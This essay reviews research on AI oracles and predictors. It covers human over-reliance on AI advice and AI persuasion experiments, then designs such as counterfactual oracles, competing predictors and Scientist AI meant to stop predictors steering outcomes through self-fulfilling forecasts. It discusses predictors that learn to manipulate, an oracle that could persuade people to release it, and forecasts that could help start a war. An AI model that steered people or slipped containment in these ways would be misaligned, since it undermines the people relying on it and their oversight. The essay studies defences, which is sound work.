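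Having more time helps people check advice in some ways. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate about 7% of the time. This happened no more often under a time limit, but the experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected right advice more often. Mitchell (2025), in *Better Together*, reports a trial in which doctors with a chatbot spent more time on each case and made safer decisions than doctors without one.

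The evidence conflicts on whether people check advice more carefully when more is at stake. In *Raising the Stakes*, participants with more to lose tended to defer more to a wrong AI. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found the opposite in experiments described in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Participants solved reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to be either right or confidently wrong. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who consulted it were 25 points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. PsyPost reports that a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on each answer raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%.

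The feedback may have mattered more than the 20 cents. A minister has far stronger reasons to get an epidemic plan right, but she won't find out immediately after approving it whether she was wrong.

### Pressure to comply

People often follow advice without being pressured to. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. The advice rarely broke safety guidelines, so following it was probably reasonable for most of them, although it didn't improve their well-being.

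An oracle could also argue for its plan to try to get more people to follow it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by about 13. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21.

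The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Checkable claims persuaded people about equally well whether they were true or false. How many of a speaker's claims were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the speaker was making things up.

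The researchers had told the AI to persuade people, so the experiment shows what an oracle could do if it chose its words for their effect. It doesn't test an oracle that only reports its best plan. The experiment also suggests the simple precaution of limiting how much an oracle may write in support of a plan and giving its readers time between messages.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is somewhat reassuring about how people will vote next year, but a minister may sign an order within an hour of reading a plan, before its effect on their opinion has had time to fade.

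### Whether checking is easier than finding

The doctors in these experiments could often have found the right answer themselves. Chanda and colleagues' doctors did so 70.8% of the time, which gave them something to compare with the AI's answer. But people would ask a powerful oracle mainly for plans they couldn't have found, so they would have no plan of their own to compare with the oracle's, and this will happen more often as oracles get better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify, so they may be least likely to check the plans that most need checking.

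None of these studies tested a plan that could cause a catastrophe, or one too advanced for any of its readers to have produced. Researchers had planted the errors, or the AI had made them by accident. The searching oracle that predicts which plans people will carry through is a harder case, because its search favours harmful plans whose faults its readers will miss. A reader who catches 90% of accidental errors might catch almost none of those faults.

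People don't need to be able to find a plan in order to check it. For example, finding out that 8,051 is not prime by dividing it by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 23 attempts. But if an oracle answers that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication, regardless of the oracle's motives or how it found the numbers.

Longer mathematical proofs can work the same way. If an oracle writes a proof in a formal language, a simple program can check that each line follows from earlier ones by permitted rules. The check works even if the proof contains an idea that no human would have had in a century. People still have to make sure that the statement proved is the one they cared about, but that is usually much easier than finding the proof.

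Suppose an education minister asks for a way to raise adult earnings, and the oracle recommends a new method of teaching five-year-olds to read. She can check what the method costs, whether it is legal and whether the studies the oracle cites exist. But the first pupils won't settle into jobs for about twenty years, and by then many other things will have affected their earnings. She could test the method in some schools first and compare their reading scores with those of other schools. She would then find out if the method doesn't teach reading, but not if it raises children's scores at seven and makes them hate books by fifteen.

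Most plans fall somewhere between these cases, and one way to make them easier to check is to get help from other AI systems. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors considered recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some also saw the model's usual accuracy and a rating of each recommendation, obtained from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. This is promising, but the other models could recognize these errors. They might not recognize a fault in a plan that only the most capable system could have written, or they might overlook the same errors it does.

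Another approach is to split the check into smaller questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people an AI's two best answers helped them considerably when the AI was right but did not clearly help when it was wrong. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers didn't show this overreliance, but they scored about 25 points lower than people who had seen the answers on questions the AI got right.

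A minister can also ask for a plan in reversible stages and approve each stage only after seeing the results of the one before. This works well for a hospital timetable. But in an epidemic, a measure may take two weeks to show up in the number of cases, so sixty days would give her about four chances to change her mind.

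## Designs meant to stop a predictor from steering

People miss many of the errors in the advice they follow, so it would help if the system giving the advice had no reason to mislead them. Hiding all of a predictor's answers would remove its influence but make it useless. Most proposed designs therefore let people read the answers, and try to remove the predictor's incentive to exploit its influence or its freedom to choose among answers that would each come true.

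### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

When the outcome depends on the forecast, an accuracy score rewards the predictor for influencing the outcome. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose scoring forecasts only when nobody reads them. They call a system trained this way a counterfactual oracle.

Suppose an investor asks such an oracle what profit a company will make next quarter, and the oracle answers $6 million. Before anybody can see the answer, a random draw decides whether to erase it. The draw spares most answers but erases this one, and an automated system stores the figure where no person can read it. Investors and customers hear no forecast, so they behave as they would have if nobody had asked. At the end of the quarter, the company reports a profit of $5 million. The automated system finds this figure in a source the designers chose beforehand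 and scores the oracle's answer against it with a proper scoring rule such as squared error. The training program then uses the score to adjust the oracle.

When the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the investor read what it wrote. The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true profit, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The answer affects the reward only after an erasure, and in those cases nobody has read it, so it can't change the profit. The oracle's best answer is the profit it expects given an erasure.

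As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. The oracle still has no reason to give that answer, because it earns no reward for anything that happens after people read it. The design requires an automated system that the oracle can't manipulate.

The design removes the incentive to exploit influence, but not the influence itself. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero for erased answers but not for the answers people read. For example, a company that would have made 6 with no forecast made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. An accurate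 public forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, one where nobody reads it. Anyone who reads the answer knew when asking that they would not be in that world. The objection is strong for a depositor, who wants to know whether the bank will fail now that everyone has seen the forecast. It is weaker for a town that asks how many people a flood would kill if nobody warned them, because the town wants to prevent those deaths.

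The design also limits what people can ask, because an automated system has to be able to check the answer. For example, doctors would have to try a medical treatment after an erasure for an oracle to learn to predict whether it works. People must also avoid asking a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased, or the first oracle might predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. Learning is slow because if the draw erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only about ten of every thousand questions, and people have to manage without answers to those ten.

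Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a short list that people consider safe. People read every answer, so this oracle may still gain from influencing events, but the short list gives it far fewer ways to do so. A "yes" or "no" is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. Such an answer could still start a bank run, and they advise against asking questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. They also warn against splitting a long answer between two oracles before scoring either, because two harmless halves could combine into a dangerous message.

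### Predictions for each possible action

In the epidemic example, a minister asked a predictor how likely each of forty policies was to stop infections and then adopted the best. As Hudson points out, a predictor used this way can influence which action people take. Specifying the action in each forecast might seem to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because a forecast changes events by changing what people do, but it leaves the choice between actions open to influence.

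Suppose policy A has a 50% chance of ending the epidemic and policy B has a 25% chance. Developers score the predictor's forecast for whichever policy the minister adopts, since nobody can observe what the other would have done. They use the logarithmic score, where higher is better. If the predictor reports both figures honestly, the minister adopts A, and the expected score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69.

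If the predictor instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, she adopts B, and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The lie improves the predictor's score but halves the chance of ending the epidemic. It is also very hard to detect, because the forecast for B was accurate and nobody tests the forecast for A.

Any other strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike would also reward this lie, because it favours predictable outcomes. In Hudson's intensive care unit, extra care cuts a patient's risk of death from 90% to 20%. Under squared error, an honest predictor expects a penalty of 0.09 if the unit withholds the extra care and 0.16 if the unit provides it. The predictor therefore does best by reporting the true 90% risk without extra care and claiming an even higher risk with it, so that the unit withholds the care.

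Othman and Sandholm proved a general version of this result in 2010. If a decision maker always takes the action with the best-looking forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single predictor will lead them to the action they would prefer if they knew the truth.

Designers could stop treating all outcomes alike and reward the predictor when, for example, an epidemic ends. But the reward would also have to account for everything else they cared about, including deaths and civil liberties, and the system would no longer be just a predictor.

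The minister could also make her decision partly at random. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision maker can get accurate forecasts for every action by giving every action some chance of being taken. One way is to divide each score by the probability of taking the action. If the minister adopts the better-looking policy 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, a score for the less likely policy counts about a hundred times as much. Let π(a) be the probability that she adopts policy a, and S(a) the predictor's expected score if she does. The predictor's overall expected score is then

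the sum over all policies of π(a) × S(a)/π(a), which equals the sum of S(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by changing which policy she favours, and a lie about either policy lowers its score.

This design requires the minister to sometimes adopt a policy she believes is bad, even "infect everybody" if that is on the list. Hudson doubts that people could commit to this, or that they would know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Very small probabilities also require a lot of data, because developers will need about 10,000 decisions to see one result of a policy she adopts once in 10,000 decisions.

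Some influence remains even if every forecast is honest, because a description of an action leaves out details. Hudson imagines a professor who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants. If the predictor says the professor won't enjoy one of them, the professor might go there anyway and order something cheap, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. Describing the actions in more detail reduces this influence but makes the list of actions much longer.

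### Predictors that compete

Hudson's own proposal lets the minister adopt her preferred policy every time. She asks two or more predictors and scores them against each other. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores, so the results always add up to zero.

Suppose two predictors know the true chances for policies A and B, and both report 25% for B. For each policy, the minister believes the more favourable forecast.

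| First predictor's forecast for A | Second predictor's forecast for A | Policy adopted | First predictor's accuracy score | Second predictor's accuracy score | First predictor's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | −0.92 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| 20% | 20% | B | −0.56 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 50% | 20% | A | −0.69 | −0.92 | +0.22 |

If both predictors tell the earlier lie about A, the minister adopts B and both forecasts become more accurate. But both improve equally, so the gains cancel out and each predictor still scores zero. Either one can then do better by telling the truth about A, because the minister then adopts A and the predictor that kept lying loses.

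A predictor could also exaggerate B's chances by claiming 80%. The minister would then adopt B, but the rival's honest forecast of 25% would score much better. Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its own forecasts, the minister adopts the best policy and every forecast for that policy is honest. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only those that make predictors compete in this way can produce this result, so developers are unlikely to create this incentive for honesty by accident.

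The minister can search a long list of policies by asking which half contains the best one, then dividing that half, and so on. For a million policies this takes about 20 comparisons. Forecasts for policies she rejects are less reliable, because a moderate lie about a rejected policy usually carries no penalty for the predictor. If she wants good forecasts for those too, she can randomise, but only among policies she would be willing to adopt, so she never has to risk infecting everybody.

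Hudson tested the idea on the small networks that had learned to steer a simulated decision-maker towards predictable actions. One version of the competition trained a network against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. Another used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two different predictions from the same network. In both versions, the forecasts' overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving, which hadn't happened under ordinary training.

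In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition against an identical copy reduced the steering about as well as removing the influence term, the part of the gradient that comes from the forecast's effect on events. This makes sense because competition multiplies the influence term by the difference between the two predictors' scores, which is zero when the predictors are identical. Competition between two different predictions reduced steering faster and further. Hudson suspects this was because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the number of predictors and the way the decision-maker combined forecasts.

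The theory's weakest point is its assumption that all the predictors have the same information. Suppose policy A has a 50% chance of success and policy B has a 45% chance, but one predictor wrongly puts B's chance at 10%. If the better-informed predictor reports 51% for B, the minister adopts B. That forecast is slightly wrong, but the rival's is far worse, so the better-informed predictor gains about 0.40, compared with zero if the minister adopted A. Competition removes the reward for making the world predictable, but a predictor can still gain by steering people towards subjects on which it is better informed than its rivals. Hudson's dropout experiment suggests that small disagreements between versions of one network don't cause this problem, and Hudson identifies unequal information as a question for further theoretical work.

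### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues try to prevent a predictor from coming to favor some outcomes over others. In their design, Scientist AI, a Predictor estimates probabilities, and separate code called the Scaffold selects which estimates to release.

The Predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities obtained by starting with a broad range of hypotheses about the world and reweighting each by how well it explains a fixed collection of data. The hypotheses and the data determine every answer, so this target does not favor any answer for what it would cause.

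The training data also need preparation, because text written by people is full of goals, boasts and lies that a system might learn to imitate. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record only that the company made this claim on a certain date. The Predictor would have to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether the product is safe.

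Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means it must not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. The rule applies to each adjustment during training and to the choice between saved versions. If developers observe what happened after an answer, they may add the outcome to a future Predictor's data as an ordinary record, but they must not use it to adjust the current one.

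Bengio and colleagues express this idea mathematically as a symmetry. If two futures were equally likely initially and differ only in how chance events turn out, training must treat them alike. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and if the predictor announces a chance of moving right between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A steering predictor could bring the marker to +10 by announcing 75% when it was to the left of +10 and 25% when it was to the right. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this because it must treat mirror-image positions alike, so it would have to pull equally hard towards −10. But it could still steer the marker towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require the symmetry of the training process because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly violate it.

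#### Who chooses the forecast

The Predictor must treat its own released answers as interventions. A newspaper's forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run is normally evidence that the bank was already in trouble. But if the Scaffold sets the forecast to 90%, the forecast is not evidence about the bank's past and only affects what depositors do next. The Predictor can therefore make one estimate of the chance of a run for each possible announcement, and it never has to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

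The Scaffold makes that choice. In the bank-run example, it would find that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if announced, and it would select one using explicit criteria. One permitted criterion is lowest predicted harm, which would presumably favor 10%. If no forecast would come true exactly, the Scaffold can look for one that comes close. The Scaffold steers when it chooses a forecast for its outcome, but its criteria are written in code that people can inspect and change.

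The Scaffold also checks answers for danger. It has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. Lu and Bengio describe using the same check on an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to interrupt an essential service or create a new security weakness, and the surrounding software would decide whether to allow it.

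#### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even after the Scaffold's checks, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They prove that at every stage of training

the probability of having a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

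All the Predictors that random starting settings could produce can be sorted into narrow bands, so that those in each band fit the training target about equally well. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the most by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

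Bengio and colleagues note that the proof is simple algebra once one assumes that C exists, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. They expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors.

In one example, the Predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm a hundred healthy users, the Predictor would have to wrongly approve about 100 harmful messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

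But the errors would probably not be independent. A Predictor that wrongly rated gradual emotional pressure as harmless could approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If 1% of the Predictors in some band had this flaw and it was enough to cause the harm, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative, that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and that dangerous Predictors could be common if the harmful errors follow patterns that training barely penalises. The enormous number in the example is therefore very weak evidence that R is small.

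Researchers also cannot simply measure C and R. They could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove it. Without these assumptions, a weaker result remains, that the system becomes safe as the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, provided the ideal posterior is safe when the Scaffold uses it. It might not be, because many answers that each add an acceptable amount of risk could add up to an unacceptable amount. The argument also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which may be wrong in an emergency.

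Bengio and colleagues place honest mistakes and deliberate misuse out of scope. They also exclude other problems, including data with too little information to recognise a hazard, deliberately rigged data or initial hypotheses, hostile queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors.

The design would also be expensive to build because developers could not start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data preparation must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and they leave tests of their main assumptions to future work. Lu and Bengio present the Predictor as one of several safeguards, alongside independent checks, monitoring and limits on what an AI system can access. That seems right while so much of the argument is untested.

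### An oracle that reports a range

Heitzig accepts that oracles influence people, since people consult them to act on the answers, but he wants to remove the oracle's choice between answers. In his example, an oracle could truthfully tell a startup founder that the company has a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success. If it announces 90%, investors put in money and the company will probably succeed, whereas if it announces 10%, they stay away and the company will probably fail. The oracle's choice among honest answers therefore helps determine what happens to the company.

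Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities using a rule that leaves it no choice. A rule that only required the set to contain the probability resulting from its announcement would still leave the oracle a choice, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% would both pass. The set of all probabilities from 0% to 100% would also pass, but it is useless.

He therefore uses a stricter rule. Readers may narrow the answer down and act on any part of it, so the set must contain every probability that could result from their doing so. It must also contain nothing else. If C is the reported set and f(C′) is the probability that results when people act on a part C′ of it, the condition is

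C = {f(C′) : C′ is a part of C}.

Several sets may satisfy this condition. The oracle reports the smallest one, called the least fixed point, which is contained in all the others. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that it exists, because enlarging a set keeps all its parts and so can only add possible reactions.

The oracle can build this set step by step, starting with the empty set, which amounts to declining to answer. In Heitzig's example, this leaves the startup with a 40% chance, so 40% must be in the set. If people acted on a forecast of 40%, the chance would be about 31% under his formula, so 31% must be in the set too. Repeating this step gives about 23%, then 17% and 14%, with the figures approaching 10%. If the answer has to be an interval, the oracle reports 10% to 40%. Heitzig proves that this method works when a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success and people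 react to a range no more extremely than to the single figures inside it.

An interval answer is harder to use. If the founder would quit her job for any chance above 25%, she can't tell from a range of 10% to 40% whether to quit. If everyone acted on the middle of the range, the company's chance of success would be about 18%. But the oracle can't announce 18%, because people would react to that figure too and change the chance again.

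The range also leaves out 80% and 90%, although announcing either would make it true. Heitzig offers another version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but its answer is 10% to 90%, which gives the founder very little information. The answer can also be awkward if it doesn't have to be an interval. When Heitzig supposed that wide ranges unsettle the founder, the smallest set ran from 10% to about 26%, with a few isolated points above that.

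The method also needs estimates of how people would react to answers the oracle never gives. These estimates are hard to check because we see only what happens after the answer it does give. Heitzig lists this among the open questions.

Taking the choice away from the oracle still doesn't make the result neutral for the people affected, because the range depends on what happens if the oracle gives no answer. If the startup had an 85% chance with no answer, the same method would give a range of 85% to 90%. The founder instead gets a discouraging answer because people happen to react badly when the oracle gives none, even though an honest forecast of 90% was available.

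Heitzig suggests his rule as a criterion for the Scaffold in Bengio and colleagues' design, which would otherwise be free to choose the forecast with the least predicted harm. The rule is attractive when people don't trust whoever defines harm or disagree about which outcome is better, but much less so for a bank run. If the chance of a run were 70% without a forecast, the oracle would report 70% to 90%, even though a forecast of 10% would have been just as true and almost everyone would have preferred it.

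## Whether steering without a goal could cause a catastrophe

A newspaper that simply republishes last month's figure can end up with runs at nine banks in ten, although it never compares that outcome with a better one. One could argue that something similar might happen with far more at stake. The argument has four premises:

1. People trust AI predictions, and read them widely enough, for the predictions to change very large outcomes.
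2. On some important questions, several different predictions would each come true if announced, and some of the outcomes are disastrous.
3. Something other than human judgement determines which of these predictions people hear.
4. Nobody corrects the course in time.

None of the premises requires the system to want anything. Training might favour a disastrous prediction because of its effects, which would be steering without a goal, or the prediction might arise by accident. The argument covers both cases, but not the separate danger of people deliberately using a predictor to do harm. All four premises have to hold for the same prediction. For example, traders' trust in an AI's oil forecasts doesn't support the argument if the dangerous prediction is about war.

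### How good AI forecasters are, and who acts on them

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

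In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the contest covers only forecasts up to four months ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) in July 2026, though the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

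Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that comparison, though Good Judgment has an interest in doing so because it sells forecasts by superforecasters. One of its objections is that an earlier model may have been copying the prediction-market prices it had seen, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Dominus (2026) looked at the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the market price they had received, and none clearly did better after allowing for the number of tests.

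A forecaster that copies prices adds little information, but it could still worsen a panic. If traders act on AI forecasts and the forecasts follow market prices, a fall in prices can produce gloomier forecasts, which cause more selling. Good Judgment gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when futures traders swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. An AI that relied on market prices would probably have changed its forecast along with the market.

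There is much less evidence that AI forecasts already affect large outcomes. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest buyers. The forecasting company Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for future regulation, and has worked for the British government. Its co-founder Toby Shevlane thinks AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on markets, because some customers use it when they trade. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of these companies, suggests that it may now be easier to produce accurate forecasts than to work out how to use them.

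That could change quickly, since AI forecasts are cheap. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Predictions can also influence people without a record of accuracy, as the rumour about Merton's bank did.

### How bad an accurate prediction can be

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that a prediction which makes itself true can be arbitrarily bad. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a donor has written a charity a cheque for £1 million but first asks the charity to predict the gift. The donor then tears up the cheque and gives one pound less than the charity predicts. The only accurate prediction is zero, so the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead gives one pound more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2 million, the only accurate prediction is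 £2 million.

Neither result depends on the size of the original cheque, or on whether the donor subtracts a pound or a penny. A charity that met many such donors and kept correcting its prediction would also reach zero, lowering the prediction by a pound each time. Armstrong's point is that the feedback between prediction and outcome can determine the result entirely, so an accurate prediction can be far from what would have happened without it.

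The example depends on an extremely strong reaction, because the gift moves pound for pound with the prediction. Suppose instead that it moves by k pounds for each pound, and that the donor also subtracts £1 out of perversity. If x is the gift the donor would have made without a prediction, the gift after a prediction P is x + k(P − x) − 1. The accurate prediction is then

P = x − 1/(1 − k).

The charity loses £2 if k is 0.5, £100 if k is 0.99, and £1 million only if k is 0.999999. A small perversity therefore causes a large loss only when the reaction is almost as large as the change in the prediction. If k is between 0.1 and 0.2, as it is for teachers' expectations, the charity would lose at most £1.25.

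Armstrong concedes that real donors are not like this. He also thinks that when predictions do fulfil themselves, notably in politics, the outcome could usually have gone either way and the prediction influenced it only slightly.

Armstrong sees a greater danger in predictions that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI to forecast next year's profit, and it predicts zero. The owner assumes that the AI has foreseen a fatal problem and closes the company, so the profit is zero. If the AI predicts $10 million, the owner may look for the only project that could make so much and put everything into it. Armstrong also imagines a forecast of £192,116,518,914.20. If 1 stands for A, 2 for B and so on, the digits spell SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns exactly that profit.

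These cases differ in how likely they are to happen without a search. An AI could easily answer zero for ordinary reasons. But with billions of possible profit figures, a predictor would be very unlikely to give one that encodes a plan unless something had selected that figure for its effect. Armstrong says that such a predictor need not be malicious, and worries that one could gradually learn to manipulate people by favouring ordinary self-fulfilling forecasts. But learning this would require training that rewards influence.

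### Two states that read a forecast of war

A forecast of war could be self-fulfilling even if it contained no hidden message. Suppose two neighbouring states read a respected forecaster's estimate of the chance of war between them this year. Neither wants war, but each wants its army ready if war is coming. Neither mobilises if the estimate is 20% or less, and both do if it is 50% or more. Between those values, each state's chance of mobilising rises linearly from zero to one, and the two states decide independently.

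War has a 2% chance if neither state mobilises, a 30% chance if one does and a 90% chance if both do. If m is each state's chance of mobilising, the chance of war is

0.02(1 − m)² + 0.3 × 2m(1 − m) + 0.9m².

Three announcements would be accurate.

| Announced chance of war | Each state's chance of mobilising | Resulting chance of war | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 0.02 |
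| 33% | 45% | 33% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 0.09 |

A government could react this way without trusting the forecaster. If it believes that its rival trusts the forecast, an announcement of 90% gives it reason to expect the rival to mobilise, and so to mobilise first. Two governments could therefore go to war because of a forecast that neither initially believed.

The states might instead have separate oracles, each of which predicts as if nobody will read its own answer. This works well if each government keeps its oracle's answers secret from the other, and if a government that receives no forecast does not mobilise. Suppose one oracle starts by assuming that the other will report a 90% chance of war. It predicts 30%, because only the rival government would receive a warning and mobilise. Given that figure, the rival's oracle predicts 11%, and the next revision brings the forecasts down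 to 2%. But if both governments can read both oracles, they would still see one answer when the other is hidden, so a forecast of 90% becomes accurate again. Rubi and Johannes point out that removing one oracle from a group may change very little.

The numbers are invented, and they imply that the states rely heavily on one forecast. Real governments also have satellites, spies and ways to talk to each other. If the forecast changed their decisions only slightly, only one figure would be accurate, and it would mostly reflect the other evidence. The example is more plausible in a crisis, when governments have little time and each fears that the other will move first.

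### What determines which forecast people hear

The answer might depend on chance. A forecaster that picked at random among the three accurate figures would announce 90% in about a third of crises. Over ten such crises, it would have a 98% chance of announcing it at least once.

If a predictor revises a provisional answer to allow for people's reactions, the answers it reaches depend on where it starts. For example, starting at 30% leads to 24%, then 11%, then 2%, while starting at 40% leads to 54%, then 90%. Such a predictor doesn't need a goal, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* argues that it doesn't need self-awareness either.

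This is somewhat reassuring about war. War between any two states is rare, so a predictor that starts from the historical frequency will start well below 33% and end at 2%. It will start higher mainly when the news is already alarming. A predictor without a goal would therefore tend to exaggerate an existing danger rather than create one in a quiet year, which fits Armstrong's remark about knife edges. The exception is a predictor that takes its starting figure from an unreliable source, such as a market during a panic.

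A pull towards predictable outcomes could also determine which forecast a predictor gives, if training keeps the versions that score best on live events. In the table, the forecast of 2% has the lowest expected error, so this pull would favour peace. But if war were 99% certain once both states had mobilised, a forecast of 99% would have an expected error of about 0.01, half that of the peaceful forecast, so the pull would favour war. Rubi and Johannes warn that the most predictable worlds may be ones where everybody is dead or a hostile superintelligence is in control, because life is chaotic. Forecasts would need enormous influence to bring about such a world, and the predictor could not be trained on the result afterwards. The war example requires much less influence, because making the outcome of mobilisation slightly more certain is enough to shift the pull from peace to war.

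Chance, the score and the starting point do not depend on how bad a war would be. People could take this into account by asking how likely war would be after each possible announcement and then choosing the announcement themselves, as Bengio and colleagues' Scaffold would. But AI forecasters have not shown that they can answer this kind of question well. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters.

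Even a good conditional forecast might treat the announcement as a sign of existing trouble rather than a cause of what follows. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can reload and replay with a single change, to test whether AI systems can distinguish the two. Governments may well trust AI forecasters because of their record on ordinary questions before anyone knows how well they predict the effects of their own forecasts.

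### Whether people would correct the course in time

Carlsmith replies that a system that doesn't seek power may do great harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people want to stop it. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's whole future.

Carlsmith compares such harm to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading. Unlike contamination, a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it and might be better at planning than they are. Carlsmith acknowledges that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison because they copy themselves well, but says they still lack the kind of agency and intelligence that worries him.

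The reply applies well to a forecaster whose predictions have drifted towards alarm. Its operators can switch it off, publish the other accurate figures or ask human forecasters for a second opinion. The forecaster won't predict something worse to keep itself in use. If its oil price forecasts go wrong this year, people can stop using it to forecast wars next year.

Still, the limit that Carlsmith describes rules out less than it seems to. A trusted forecaster has no army and won't resist correction, but the governments that read its forecasts have armies, and people who have acted on those forecasts may resist. Once both states have mobilised, switching off the forecaster would not make them demobilise, because each government now has direct evidence that the other is preparing for war. Announcing a 2% chance of war would no longer be believable or true.

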